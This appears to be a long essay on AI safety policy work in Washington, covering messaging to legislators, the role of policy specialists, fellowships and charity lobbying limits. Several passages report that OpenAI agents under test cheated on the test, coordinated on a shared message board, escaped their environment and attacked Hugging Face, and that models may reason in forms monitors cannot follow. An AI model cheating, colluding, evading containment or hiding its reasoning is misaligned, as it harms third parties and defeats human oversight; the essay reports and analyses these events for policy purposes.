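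Both sides' arguments are therefore weaker in Washington. ControlAI can hardly claim now that members are unaware of extinction risk, and advocates who prefer to discuss nearer risks can't assume that the idea will sound bizarre. A staffer in 2026 is more likely to argue with a proposed ban than to be baffled by it. Soares's friend had warned against applying lessons from one year to another, noting that the success of blunt messages in 2025 doesn't mean they would have worked in 2023. Much of García Martínez's advice also comes from Britain, where Coxon's post may have mattered less.

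### A test on the public

The most recent test of these messages involved members of the public, not legislators. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the opinion research firm Engagious, describes two rounds of focus groups, held on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. Engagious recruited conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It didn't name a sponsor or give the number of participants.

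Its first script argued that people should worry about catastrophic AI because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants hadn't heard about the attack, and many were horrified. Warnings about future risks that had seemed like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

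Engagious also changed other parts of the script, adding an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction and describing AI as dehumanising instead of claiming that it makes people dumber. The tests therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the Hugging Face story. Still, the first result is a reason for caution about relying on famous names. García Martínez opens with them and reports good results, but she was talking to British politicians, and her list also includes scientists who don't run AI companies.

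The firm recommends starting with present-day problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then covering the Hugging Face attack, future catastrophe and the rules that would help. This order partly supports both sides, since it begins with nearer risks but also includes the danger of AI "all-by-itself". The firm's six proposed measures included government testing, incident reporting and a kill switch, but not a ban. In the first round, people supported all six whether or not they worried about catastrophe. An advocate might therefore win support for incident reporting without convincing anyone about extinction, but the tests don't show how to win support for a ban.

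Conservatives liked specific measures better than "more regulation" in general, and some of the men worried that nothing would bind China. One liberal woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Legislators may have the same doubts, but they also hear from party leaders and company lobbyists before they vote. They also had less reason to be surprised by the attack, which was already the subject of letters and bills in Congress.

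### Belief, opening and request

Much of this dispute conflates what a group believes, what it says first and what it asks for, though these can vary separately. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues for MIRI, proposes halting dangerous advances in AI while keeping today's safe uses. Green-Lowe also feared superintelligence, but asked for audits.

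| | Main fear | Opening | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Extinction | The experts' statement of 2023 | Binding rules in the UK, a global ban in the US |
| MIRI | Extinction | The danger, named plainly | An international halt |
| Center for AI Policy | Misaligned superintelligence | Catastrophic risk and the need for audits | Mandatory audits |
| Orpheus in 2023 | Extinction | Global security risks | Licences for advanced AI |

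Choosing what to say first is mostly a question of how to teach the subject. Even García Martínez, who wants lawmakers to hear about extinction, thinks it can seem abrupt to bring up a superintelligence escaping its developers before explaining how AI systems work. She also wants lawmakers to be able to repeat the argument to colleagues and constituents, so she uses short phrases such as "AI is grown, not built". Starting with a cyberattack to make the argument easier to follow isn't deceptive, as long as the speaker gets to the main concern or answers honestly when asked.

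The risks advocates talk about should depend on their beliefs as well as their tactics. Plain speech requires people to say what they think, and they may not think that everyone will die. One reader of Soares's essay wouldn't say that AI development should simply stop, and thought that many ways of stopping it could make things worse. A researcher who worries most about engineered viruses is speaking plainly when they talk about viruses.

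What advocates ask for depends on what the particular office can do. Soares would object that a small request makes a large fear hard to believe. Advocates can answer by explaining how the measure would help reduce the danger they fear, as Green-Lowe did when he said that better data and more analysts would make a later pause possible. If they can't explain this, they are probably asking for the wrong thing.

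### One finding told two ways

Suppose a policy specialist wants a House office to support the FRONTIER Act's rule that developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours. The finding is that AI systems under test attacked Hugging Face. A version built around cybersecurity might go like this:

> "In July, AI systems that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and attacked another company. No federal AI law requires developers to report an incident like that. We'd like your boss to support a rule that makes them report it to the government within 72 hours."

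A version built around extinction could use the same fact and make the same request:

> "In July, AI systems that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and attacked another company. People could still stop those systems. We're worried that they won't be able to stop much more capable ones, and that losing control of one could kill everyone. The government can't tell whether that danger is growing if it doesn't hear about the early cases. We'd like your boss to support a rule that requires developers to report these incidents within 72 hours."

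A legislative assistant can repeat the first version to a busy member in half a minute, and the member can agree with it without having a view on superintelligence. Josh Hawley took this approach in September, when he sent Altman a letter with 16 questions about the attack and OpenAI's response, as LaCasse reports. But if the specialist's real fear is extinction, the first version leaves out the reason for the visit. It also encourages a narrow fix, such as better security for test environments, which might do little about systems that developers have already released.

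The second version explains why an AI safety group cares and why the rule should cover more than hacking. It also goes beyond the evidence, because the attack shows only that a developer failed to contain its systems during a test, not that future systems will be impossible to stop. The specialist has to present that part as a judgement and be ready to defend it. Overstating what the incident proves would do more harm than leaving extinction out. For an office that has already heard about Coxon, the second version adds only a few sentences and leaves the specialist nothing to reveal later. With a staffer who is new to AI, it would be sensible to pause for questions after the first two sentences.

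## What do policy specialists do in technical safety groups?

Policy specialists in technical safety organisations connect the researchers' findings with what lawmakers and officials can use. For example, before the group asks a House office to support a 72-hour reporting rule, a specialist finds the rule in a long bill, checks which incidents it would cover, and works out how far the group's research supports it. Policy work isn't always a separate post. At METR, a nonprofit that works with AI companies to study their models, the president testifies to the Senate himself.

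### The daily work

A lot of the job is reading. The discussion draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 ran to 269 pages, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. A specialist reads such a text to find out whom it covers, what they would have to do and who would enforce it. The blogger thezvi asked much the same questions in a first look at the FRONTIER Act, in *AI #179 Part 2*. Enforcement would depend on one under secretary of commerce, with no role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI models. If that official chose not to enforce the rules, nobody else could, because the bill would also stop the states from doing so. thezvi declined to judge the whole bill without a full reading, which is a good habit for a specialist under pressure to give a quick opinion.

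Other problems in a bill are technical, and a lawyer might miss them. Someone who knows how companies test and release models could probably have spotted SB 1047's trouble with open models, or the AI Kill Switch Act's gap for structured testing, in an afternoon.

Specialists also respond to agencies' requests for public comment. Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy thinks a comment is more useful than a paper on a group's own website because at least one official has to skim the comment. He doubts that either achieves much unless somebody also talks to the people making the decision.

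Policy specialists also need to tell researchers what officials want to know, because researchers rarely hear it. On 30 September 2026, a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that policymakers don't know how many incidents happen because companies may never report them. Ruben Gallego asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people couldn't interpret. "Minus 12 months," replied Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that tests whether AI models deceive people. A year earlier, researchers had found an OpenAI model reasoning in text that wasn't all English and that they couldn't fully follow. Both senators' concerns could become research projects if specialists pass them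 on.

Some offices need much simpler help. In December 2024, Green-Lowe met at least five offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. In April 2025, the director of a member's district office asked him for something explaining what a data centre is.

Policy specialists then have to fit findings into a short memo. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) follows a common format, covering what happened, why it matters, and what policymakers can do. It describes the July attack as the first "publicly disclosed and verified" case of AI models compromising an uninvolved party's systems from start to finish without human direction. Without the words "publicly disclosed and verified", that claim might have been wrong, because Reuters revealed in early September that OpenAI's agents had hacked a German website in May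 (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*).

A congressional witness usually needs a long written statement and a much shorter spoken one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, had five minutes to speak at the September hearing. According to Kokotajlo (2026), *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he told senators that AI companies might automate AI research any year now, and that his personal guess was a 50 per cent chance by the end of 2028. Calling the number a guess makes it harder for a senator to repeat it as a finding.

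A specialist can go through the draft with the witness, asking what supports each sentence, and help the witness practise answering questions from outside their field. At the same hearing, Gary Peters and Joni Ernst worried that China would carry on if the US slowed down. Tests of American models can't show whether China would, and a witness who has practised saying so is less likely to improvise an answer.

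### From a report to a Senate hearing

METR's work on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face went from report to Senate testimony in five weeks. OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, to analyse only what happened between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI and published a 91-page report on 26 August.

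METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) opens by stating who did the work and for how long, and says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reports that the investigators listed limits to what they had established, including about earlier training incidents and the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Citing the report as a full account of OpenAI's conduct therefore overstates what it established.

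Cotra gave her own opinions separately in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published the same week. She called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last, and said that these views were her own, not those of her employer or fellow investigators. A senator could therefore rely on METR's findings without accepting her forecast. But the distinction between her views and METR's is easy to miss. Stan described her as an independent researcher when reporting that she would brief senators on 16 September. She was independent of OpenAI, but METR's report lists her as METR staff, and she was presenting METR's findings.

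On 30 September, Chris Painter, METR's president, testified at the subcommittee's hearing. In his written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), he said policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems do. When he spoke, he summarized the investigation in a few numbers: OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, some 1,200 had joined a shared message board, and around 700 had taken part in the attack. He also explained that the break-in was an offshoot of a larger effort to cheat on the test, which senators might not have learned from the headlines.

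Painter asked the government and companies to publish more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work, and incidents in which agents misbehave. According to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026), several senators supported more public reporting, but the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, was more interested in making developers pay for damage.

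House Democrats had asked for hearings more than two weeks before the report came out, so the report didn't cause Congress's interest in the attack. But it gave senators an account from people who didn't work for OpenAI. Its limits also gave others an argument for stronger investigative powers. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They proposed a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR.

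METR might gain money and influence from such a body, so its specialists should say so when they support the idea. It already has an unusual position, and "METR's monopoly on trust" was a topic on Schneider, Lambert and Sun's podcast *ModelTalk*. If Congress relies on one small nonprofit for its facts, the nonprofit's errors will be hard to catch, and a company that dislikes its findings could deny it further access.

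### Where organisations put the role

METR and Apollo Research both sent their most senior people to the September hearing. Apollo's Hobbhahn asked for independent tests throughout a model's development, closer monitoring, and measures to keep models' reasoning readable to people. Neither Liu nor Krishnan reports that Hobbhahn or METR's Painter asked for a vote on a particular bill. US tax law defines lobbying as trying to influence specific legislation, so a group can recommend a kind of policy without lobbying.

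FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, brings technologists and policymakers together. Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official who testified in 2025 about two races, gave a talk called *DoD & AGI Preparedness* at one of its events in Washington. He said that many people, including some in the room, had until recently thought it dangerous to discuss AGI with Washington because the attention might speed up the race. He blamed their silence for how little Washington knew. He also wanted a treaty with China and plans to nationalise AGI development in an emergency. A group that hosts such a talk can expose officials to an argument without adopting it, though it still chooses whom to invite.

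MIRI goes further by having its researchers work out how to carry out a policy it openly wants. Its technical governance team drafted the institute's proposed agreement to halt superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety does research and leaves lobbying to its action fund, which was an outside sponsor of SB 1047.

| Organisation | Who takes its work to officials | What they bring | Informs or lobbies |
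|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Its president and investigators | Test results, incident findings, requests for disclosure | Informs, and recommends general policies |
| Apollo Research | Its chief executive | Findings about deceptive models, requests for outside testing | Informs, and recommends general policies |
| FAR.AI | Speakers at its events | Contact between technologists and policymakers | Informs |
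| MIRI | Its leaders and technical governance team | The case for a halt, and a draft agreement | Advocates a halt; Nate Soares also advised SB 1047's drafters |
| Center for AI Safety | The center and its action fund | Research from one, support for bills from the other | The action fund lobbies |

Each arrangement has a drawback. METR needs companies' permission to study their models, and might find it harder to get if it campaigned for a bill they opposed. Staying out of campaigns may also make METR more believable, as it seems to have done for the caucus staffer in the veterans' experiments. But offices also want to know which bill deals with the danger, and a group that never answers leaves that choice to others. A separate action fund can answer if it has the money to hire lobbyists, though they may have other clients. One reader of Green-Lowe's work noted that OpenAI and the Center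 for AI Safety's action fund shared several lobbyists, all from one firm, in 2024.

### Policies that need better tools

Some AI rules rely on methods that nobody has developed yet. In *Position*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) compared policy documents from the EU, the US and China with the state of machine learning research, and found gaps in what governments could do about data, computing power, models and their output. Filling such gaps is often called technical AI governance. Reuel and colleagues wanted researchers to help governments decide which risks to put first, turn broad aims into specific requirements, and check whether companies comply.

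The simplest example is the threshold that decides which models a law covers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's law uses 10^26. Operations are fairly easy to count, but they measure the computation used to train a model rather than its capabilities, so better algorithms can make the threshold out of date.

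Some newer proposals need thresholds that are even harder to write. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues consider what the US would need to do to slow AI development if it had to. It would first have to specify how much automation of AI research is likely to create severe risks, then give companies a reason to move resources away from the most dangerous work. They aren't sure that slowing down would be worthwhile, but think it can't be done well without preparation. Lambert, one of the hosts of *ModelTalk*, doubts that anyone can measure the frontier. A specialist who asks for a threshold should therefore be ready to explain who would measure it and how.

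The next problem is evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. Biden's 2023 executive order asked developers to report the results of adversarial tests, and the EU's act requires such tests for the most capable general-purpose models. But in 2024, nobody knew how to do evaluations both comprehensively and reliably. Reuel and colleagues found that many kinds of risk had no test at all. Researchers have built many more tests since then, but Hobbhahn's answer to Gallego suggests that some methods could also stop working. If people can no longer follow a model's reasoning, they lose one of the best ways to notice that it is deceiving them. Hobbhahn told the senators that another AI model could perhaps translate the reasoning, but he called this solution "very brittle".

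Audits depend on evaluations and access. Under the bill Illinois passed in 2026, an auditor only checks whether a company follows its own safety plan, according to Transformer. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would also need a standard for deciding whether the plan was adequate. Without one, two competent verifiers could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the model is safe enough.

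The questions are clearer after an incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active, and whether the agents colluded or deceived people. The investigators would then look for the cause, for instance by tracing the behaviour to a particular training run, and judge whether the developer's planned fix would address it. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, far longer than the six days its own team had at OpenAI. Someone drafting a bill could turn this list into a duty to preserve records and admit investigators.

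Verification, or checking that a company or country is following the rules, may be the hardest of these problems. Biden's order required companies to report their plans to train certain large models, but Reuel and colleagues found no method to verify that one was being trained. Researchers had proposed chips that would limit or report the number of computations they performed. Fist and colleagues still list verification technology among the things the US needs to develop, so that parties who don't trust each other can make agreements. Ernst fears that China wouldn't pause, and a pause might be easier to support if each country could see whether the other had stopped.

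Better tools may let researchers estimate the chance that a model will help someone make a weapon, but how much risk the public should accept is a political question. Reuel and colleagues themselves warn that governing AI involves value judgements. If a specialist presents a chosen risk limit as a measurement, legislators may not realise that the choice is theirs.

### Are there too many researchers?

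Green-Lowe thinks the field has plenty of people who study policy and far too few who promote it. In spring 2025, he searched the public websites and LinkedIn profiles of people working on AI governance in the US. He counted those with titles such as "researcher", "fellow" or "policy analyst" as researchers, and those in government relations or communications as advocates. He divided managers' time between the two and allocated support staff in proportion. He estimated the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

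He left out government employees, most professors, researchers who work on technical alignment, and the ten staff of his own center. Even if all ten were advocates, the ratio would still be about 3.1. He didn't publish the list of names, because some groups prefer a low profile, but he offered to show it to people he trusted who had a specific concern. Outsiders therefore can't easily check how he classified borderline cases, and there must have been many.

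He wants more advocates partly because he thinks the main problem is that companies profit from taking risks with other people's lives, and that only political action can change this. Research contributes by making advocates more effective, so its value depends on how many advocates there are to use it.

Suppose the 258 people Green-Lowe counted could do either job, and each researcher made every advocate 1 per cent more effective. The best split would then be 79 researchers and 179 advocates, which would achieve nearly twice as much as the split he found. If each researcher helped more, the best split would move closer to half and half but never pass it. This supports Green-Lowe as long as each extra researcher adds the same benefit and research has no other use. But a method for verifying a treaty may be useless until it is finished, when it makes the treaty possible. Companies and regulators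 also use research without going through an advocate.

He suspects that funders prefer research because most of them used to do it. Using public profiles again, he found that the staff of five large funders of AI safety work included the equivalent of about 19 people with academic-style research backgrounds and five with experience in political advocacy. He didn't count policy research at a Washington think tank as advocacy, so someone who did might find a smaller gap in the same profiles. The figures also don't show whether the staff's backgrounds led to the preference, since funders who had good reasons to prefer research would probably hire researchers to assess it.

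Green-Lowe had a stake in the argument, because most of the field's large funders had refused to support his center before it closed, but that doesn't make his count wrong. Some funders had begun to look for policy expertise. Open Philanthropy, one of the largest, hired a governance expert in April 2025, and Longview Philanthropy advertised for one that June.

A common objection to Green-Lowe is that the policies aren't ready. One reader agreed with much of what he wrote but thought the field still lacked good enough answers. Green-Lowe replies that an imperfect rule is better than none, and that the office his model bill would have created could update the thresholds. He put the bill's cost at about $60 million a year for the government and $1 billion for industry. If it gave even a 0.1 per cent chance of avoiding a billion deaths, and each life were worth $1 million, the benefit would be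 $1 trillion.

But the 0.1 per cent is an assumption, and people who think the policies aren't ready dispute it. Their objection is stronger for some policies than for others. Protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents need almost no new technology, so there is little reason to wait for more research before promoting them. A global halt needs verification methods that don't fully exist, so advocates could win political support for one and then find that nobody can enforce it. Green-Lowe lists eleven policies that researchers proposed but nobody developed into detailed drafts. Those policies may be missing the drafting that policy specialists do between research and advocacy.

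Another reply is that advocates need research to have something credible to say. Green-Lowe partly accepts this, but he ranks work by its distance from changing companies' incentives. Persuading officials is one step away, drafting policies is two, commenting on proposals is three, and papers that estimate facts without recommending a policy are at least four. METR's report was mostly an attempt to establish facts, so it would rank near the bottom. Yet within five weeks its findings had reached a Senate subcommittee, giving senators of both parties something specific to discuss.

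He could answer that people had to take the report there. To account for researchers who do some advocacy, he assumes they spend a tenth of their time on it and are half as effective as professionals, which still leaves nearly three researchers for every advocate. Cotra and Painter don't fit that assumption well. Senators wanted to hear from Cotra because she had investigated the attack, and a full-time advocate reading from the same report would have had less to offer. But very few researchers will have a finding that senators ask to hear about, and even METR's has not yet changed a federal law.

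## How can a technical group build policy expertise?

A technical safety organisation that wants to be useful to legislators can hire a former legislative staffer, train one of its researchers, second someone to government, or work through a partner that already knows legislators' offices. A group of 20 people can't do all of these at once. Which one it should start with depends on what it lacks, and technical groups can misjudge that if they mistake knowledge of policy for knowledge of politics.

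### Policy knowledge and political experience

Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, insists that policy knowledge and political experience are different kinds of expertise. Someone with policy knowledge can say which rules would work. He thinks most people at think tanks such as RAND or Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have this kind, because they write fairly academic papers about what a government might usefully adopt. Political experience comes from working on campaigns, serving in government, or leading groups that try to get particular politicians to do particular things. A policy researcher may know what an incident-reporting rule should contain but not know that the committee's chair has promised to let a colleague lead on the subject.

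He applied the distinction to himself. Although he had degrees in political science and law and had interned for a senator, he hired people who each had at least ten years of experience on Capitol Hill, and he regularly took their advice. His center closed despite this, so experienced staff don't guarantee success.

Green-Lowe also warns against relying on first-time congressional fellows for political advice. Powerful people may not speak candidly around someone so junior, and a newcomer has usually seen Congress under only one party split. That limited experience is a particular problem now because anyone who first came to the Hill in 2025 or 2026 has only seen Republicans run both chambers under a Republican president, and in January Democrats will run both under the same president.

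One critic replied that a team of ten has to select for so many qualities that it can't also require political experience, and that it can consult outsiders instead. The critic was defending a funder, but a small research group is in much the same position. It needs one person who can tell good outside advice from bad, because researchers who have never worked in politics can't easily do that. It probably doesn't need several political veterans.

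### Cost, speed and what is missing

Fellowship pay gives a rough idea of what such a person costs. The Horizon Fellowship, which places technologists in government and think tanks, will pay $130,000 in 2027 to people who typically have at least three years of relevant experience or a PhD. Those with 12 or more years, including leadership experience, will get at least $190,000. Both groups receive $17,000 towards benefits, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

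| Route | Cost to the group | Time before it helps | What it fails to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire someone with legislative experience | A senior salary | A few months | The ability to judge technical claims |
| Train a researcher | Research time | Six months to a year | Contacts, and a sense of when a bill can move |
| Second someone to government | A year or more without that person | About two years | Help in the meantime, or any certainty that the person will return |
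| Work through a partner | Little at first, then fees or shared control | Weeks | Expertise that stays in the group |

The times for hiring, training and finding a partner are estimates, and a good candidate could beat them.

Hiring looks like the best first step because a technical group can make up for what the hire doesn't know. A former committee lawyer may not be able to tell whether a test supports a claim, but can ask 20 colleagues who can. None of them could tell the lawyer what the committee's chair will accept. January is also a good time to look, because a party that loses its majority also loses committee staff posts. Some experienced Republican aides will probably need work just as supporters of AI bills need Republican votes. The group should ask about restrictions on former staff. Federal law bars well-paid former House staff from lobbying their old office or committee for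 a year, and for Senate staff the ban covers the whole Senate.

Training a researcher is cheaper, and the researcher can already explain the work. Orpheus and hath discuss how someone with little policy background can learn to brief staffers. Orpheus asked people who had done it what they said, what had surprised them and what mistakes they had made. He also role-played meetings with policymakers he already knew, asked them for blunt feedback, and practised in low-stakes meetings. He recommends books too, including *Master of the Senate*, Robert Caro's account of Lyndon Johnson's Senate years.

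Horizon runs a more formal option, a virtual career accelerator that lasts from September to May. According to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026), a graduate student or professor can use it to do policy projects alongside their research and explore an affiliation with a Washington organisation. The group also doesn't have to choose its best scientist for policy work. 80,000 Hours' *The case for taking your technical expertise to the field of AI* reports, from conversations with experts in Washington, that policy employers can be keen to hire people with just a bachelor's degree in computer science or a master's in machine learning. 80,000 Hours gives career advice and wants more technical people to enter policy, so it has some reason to be encouraging about their job prospects.

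A partner can be useful within weeks because it already has the contacts. It may also have more legal freedom. US tax law lets social welfare organisations registered under section 501(c)(4) lobby without limit, according to the Congressional Research Service (2010). The Center for AI Safety's action fund works alongside the center in a similar way. But the partner chooses which bills to push and how to describe the evidence, and the research group learns little if it only sends documents. The group should at least send a researcher to the meetings and keep the right to approve any sentence about its own results.

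### Fellowships in Congress

Secondment to Congress usually means a fellowship. An outside organisation pays the fellow, who works under the direction of a member's office or a committee. Three programmes place many of the technologists who become fellows.

The nonprofit TechCongress places people only in Congress. Sixteen fellows arrived in January 2026, and equal numbers join Democratic and Republican offices (TechCongress, 2026). Fifteen had taken up posts when TechCongress published *Where They're Serving* (2026). The 2027 class will have two levels. Senior fellows need at least eight years of work or postgraduate study, serve from January to December, and receive $100,600. Early-career fellows need two to six years and serve from January to October at an annual rate of $78,000, or about $65,000 for the ten months. The program also offers up to $425 a month towards health insurance and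 up to $2,000 for relocation (TechCongress, 2026).

TechCongress fellows spend three weeks learning about procedure, committee jurisdiction, memos and oversight letters, then another three weeks finding an office. No fellow has failed to find one, according to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*. Applicants must be US citizens or eligible for Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), and fellows must work in person in Washington.

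Horizon places fellows in agencies and think tanks as well as Congress. Fellows train part-time and remotely from January to March, choose a host in April and May, and usually start in the summer. They serve for 12 months and can often stay for a second term. Junior fellows, who typically have less than three years' experience, serve for six months and can go only to think tanks. Horizon pays them a base salary of at least $78,000.

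The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs the largest programme. It chose 148 fellows for 2025–26, of whom 102 went to the executive branch and 38 to Congress, according to AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026). Only six of the 38 were in its special AI cohort. People can now apply directly to that cohort, and AAAS has invited employers, including companies, to nominate colleagues, according to Vanderbilt School of Medicine's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025).

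These programmes are slow for a group deciding only now to build expertise. Last June, TechCongress closed applications for fellowships starting in January 2027. It will next open them in summer 2027, for fellowships starting in January 2028. A researcher who took that route would finish in early 2029, as another new Congress starts. Horizon closed its 2027 applications in August. Its AI Rapid Response Fellowship places people in the executive branch as soon as possible, but accepts only people who already have government or policy experience.

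The researcher may also not come back. More than 90 per cent of Horizon's alumni have moved into full-time roles in policy and government. TechCongress says about a third of its fellows stay in government, a third go to think tanks and civil society, and a third return to industry in jobs closer to policy. Of the more than 130 fellows it has placed, 35 became full-time congressional staffers. These are good results for the programmes, which aim to get technical people into public service. But a research group that sends one of its 20 staff should expect to lose that person, though it would gain a friendly contact in government.

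A friend of the group who becomes a fellow has no obligation to help it. TechCongress makes fellows sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest, and it asks about past, current and future activities, paid or unpaid. A researcher who has agreed to return to a group with a bill before Congress should disclose that, and the group shouldn't ask for favours during the fellowship. Some critics also object to the tech industry's links with these fellowships. Most small groups would do better to hire former fellows. Someone with a technical degree and a year or two in a committee office has some technical and policy expertise, though Green-Lowe would still want a more experienced person on call.

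Secondment can be simpler outside Congress. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows some nonprofits to lend staff to federal agencies for up to two years at a time, if an agency first certifies them as eligible. Britain's technology department offers year-long fellowships to people seconded from industry, and the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, can pay above normal civil service rates, according to Transformer.

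### A computer scientist in the Senate

Kiri Wagstaff worked on machine learning for space exploration at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory for 19 years and helped operate a Mars rover. *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2026) describes the year she then spent advising Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat. She joined through the AAAS rapid-response cohort in 2023. AAAS moved much faster than it normally does, interviewing her on 15 August and making an offer three days later, and she flew to Washington on 30 August. Her five colleagues in the cohort included a researcher from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

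Wagstaff analysed AI bills for the office, but also worked on bills about NASA, commercial space and aviation. She met constituents, companies and federal agencies to find out what they wanted, and taught Kelly's staff how to use AI in their work. An AI safety group that hopes to place a frontier model expert in a senator's office should expect that the expert will be given other work too.

She also helped write a bill. She listed ideas for AI legislation, Kelly picked the ones he liked, and she developed those with a team. One became the Consumers LEARN AI Act, which would require the commerce secretary to draw up a national strategy for teaching people what AI can and can't do, and to run a public campaign in several languages. The plan's examples included using AI for personal finance or health advice. Kelly introduced the bill with Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, on 30 July 2024,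 11 months after Wagstaff arrived. A companion bill followed in the House that September.

Neither became law. Members reintroduced the proposal in May 2025, combined with another bill on AI education, after Wagstaff had left. The bill had a sponsor from each party and placed no requirements on AI companies, but it still didn't pass during her year or the months after it. TechCongress tells applicants that fellows rarely pass a bill, and it judges fellows mostly by what they learn.

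She came away thinking that Congress badly wants technical people. By her count, there were about 90 openings for 36 AAAS congressional fellows, so an office that wanted a fellow would probably not get one. The figure may overstate how many fellows Congress would take if more were available, since several offices might compete for the same fellow, but it fits Horizon's claim that most of its fellows receive multiple offers.

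Wagstaff advises scientists who stay outside government to write a one-page policy brief and deliver it in person if they can. She also suggests answering the government's requests for information. The White House received more than 10,000 comments on its AI Action Plan, but only 350 on its plan for AI research and development. A technical group would probably have more influence on the research and development plan, because officials could plausibly read all the comments and the questions were closer to the group's field.

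### Bringing staffers to the researchers

A group can bring congressional staff to its researchers instead of sending a researcher to Congress. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) invites staffers to its campus for three days each year. *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (Stanford HAI, 2026) lists 15 sessions for 10 to 12 August, on subjects from chips to health care, plus visits to a robotics centre and a particle accelerator. One hour was on making AI safe and robust, and another was on AI agents. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke at one of the dinners.

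A small safety group can't offer that range or those speakers, but it could run a half-day session on one subject it knows well. It could show staffers a live evaluation, let them read what a model wrote while it was working, and point out where two researchers disagree about what the model was doing. Staffers would then better understand a later one-page summary. Congress restricts who can pay for its employees' travel, so the session would be easier to hold in Washington.

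These sessions also help the researchers. A staffer who asks what an agency would do with a test result may expose a gap nobody in the lab had noticed. The Foundation for American Innovation uses a longer version of this approach. Its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship trains mid-career staff from Congress and the administration, and it sends more senior policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

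### What counts as lobbying for a charity

Once the group starts asking offices to support bills, it has to track what it spends on this. Most US research nonprofits are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. They can lobby within limits but may not take part in election campaigns at all, as the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022) explains.

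The "specific legislation" in the tax definition of lobbying includes introduced bills and any specific proposal that the charity supports or opposes, according to IRS instructions. Asking an office to back Lori Trahan's planned rewrite of the FRONTIER Act could therefore be lobbying even before she introduces it. Explaining how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment or commenting on an agency's proposed regulation is not lobbying.

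Under the law, a charity engages in direct lobbying when it tells legislators or their staff what it thinks of a bill, and in grassroots lobbying when it urges the public to contact them about one.

Two exceptions in section 4911 of the tax code matter a great deal to technical groups. One is for nonpartisan analysis, study or research. A paper can qualify even if it concludes that a bill is good or bad, as long as it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own view. The charity must not distribute it only to people on one side, and the paper can't directly urge readers to act on the bill.

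The other exception is for technical advice that a committee or another government body requests in writing. A request from one member for their own use isn't enough. Testimony qualifies, and a witness can give an opinion on a bill if the committee asked for one. The charity has to make its answer available to every member of the committee. If a committee lawyer phones to ask what the group thinks of a draft, the specialist should ask for a written request from the committee before replying.

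### How much a charity can spend

By default, a charity can lose its tax exemption if lobbying makes up a "substantial part" of its activities, and the law sets no figure for that. A charity can get a definite limit by choosing the expenditure test in section 501(h), which it does by filing Form 5768 at any time in the tax year. The choice stays in force until the charity revokes it.

The limit depends on how much the charity spends on its exempt purposes, which for a research group is most of its budget. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the schedule:

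| Spending on exempt purposes | Lobbying limit |
|---|---|
| Up to $500,000 | 20% |
| $500,000 to $1 million | $100,000, plus 15% of the amount over $500,000 |
| $1 million to $1.5 million | $175,000, plus 10% of the amount over $1 million |
| $1.5 million to $17 million | $225,000, plus 5% of the amount over $1.5 million |
| Over $17 million | $1 million |

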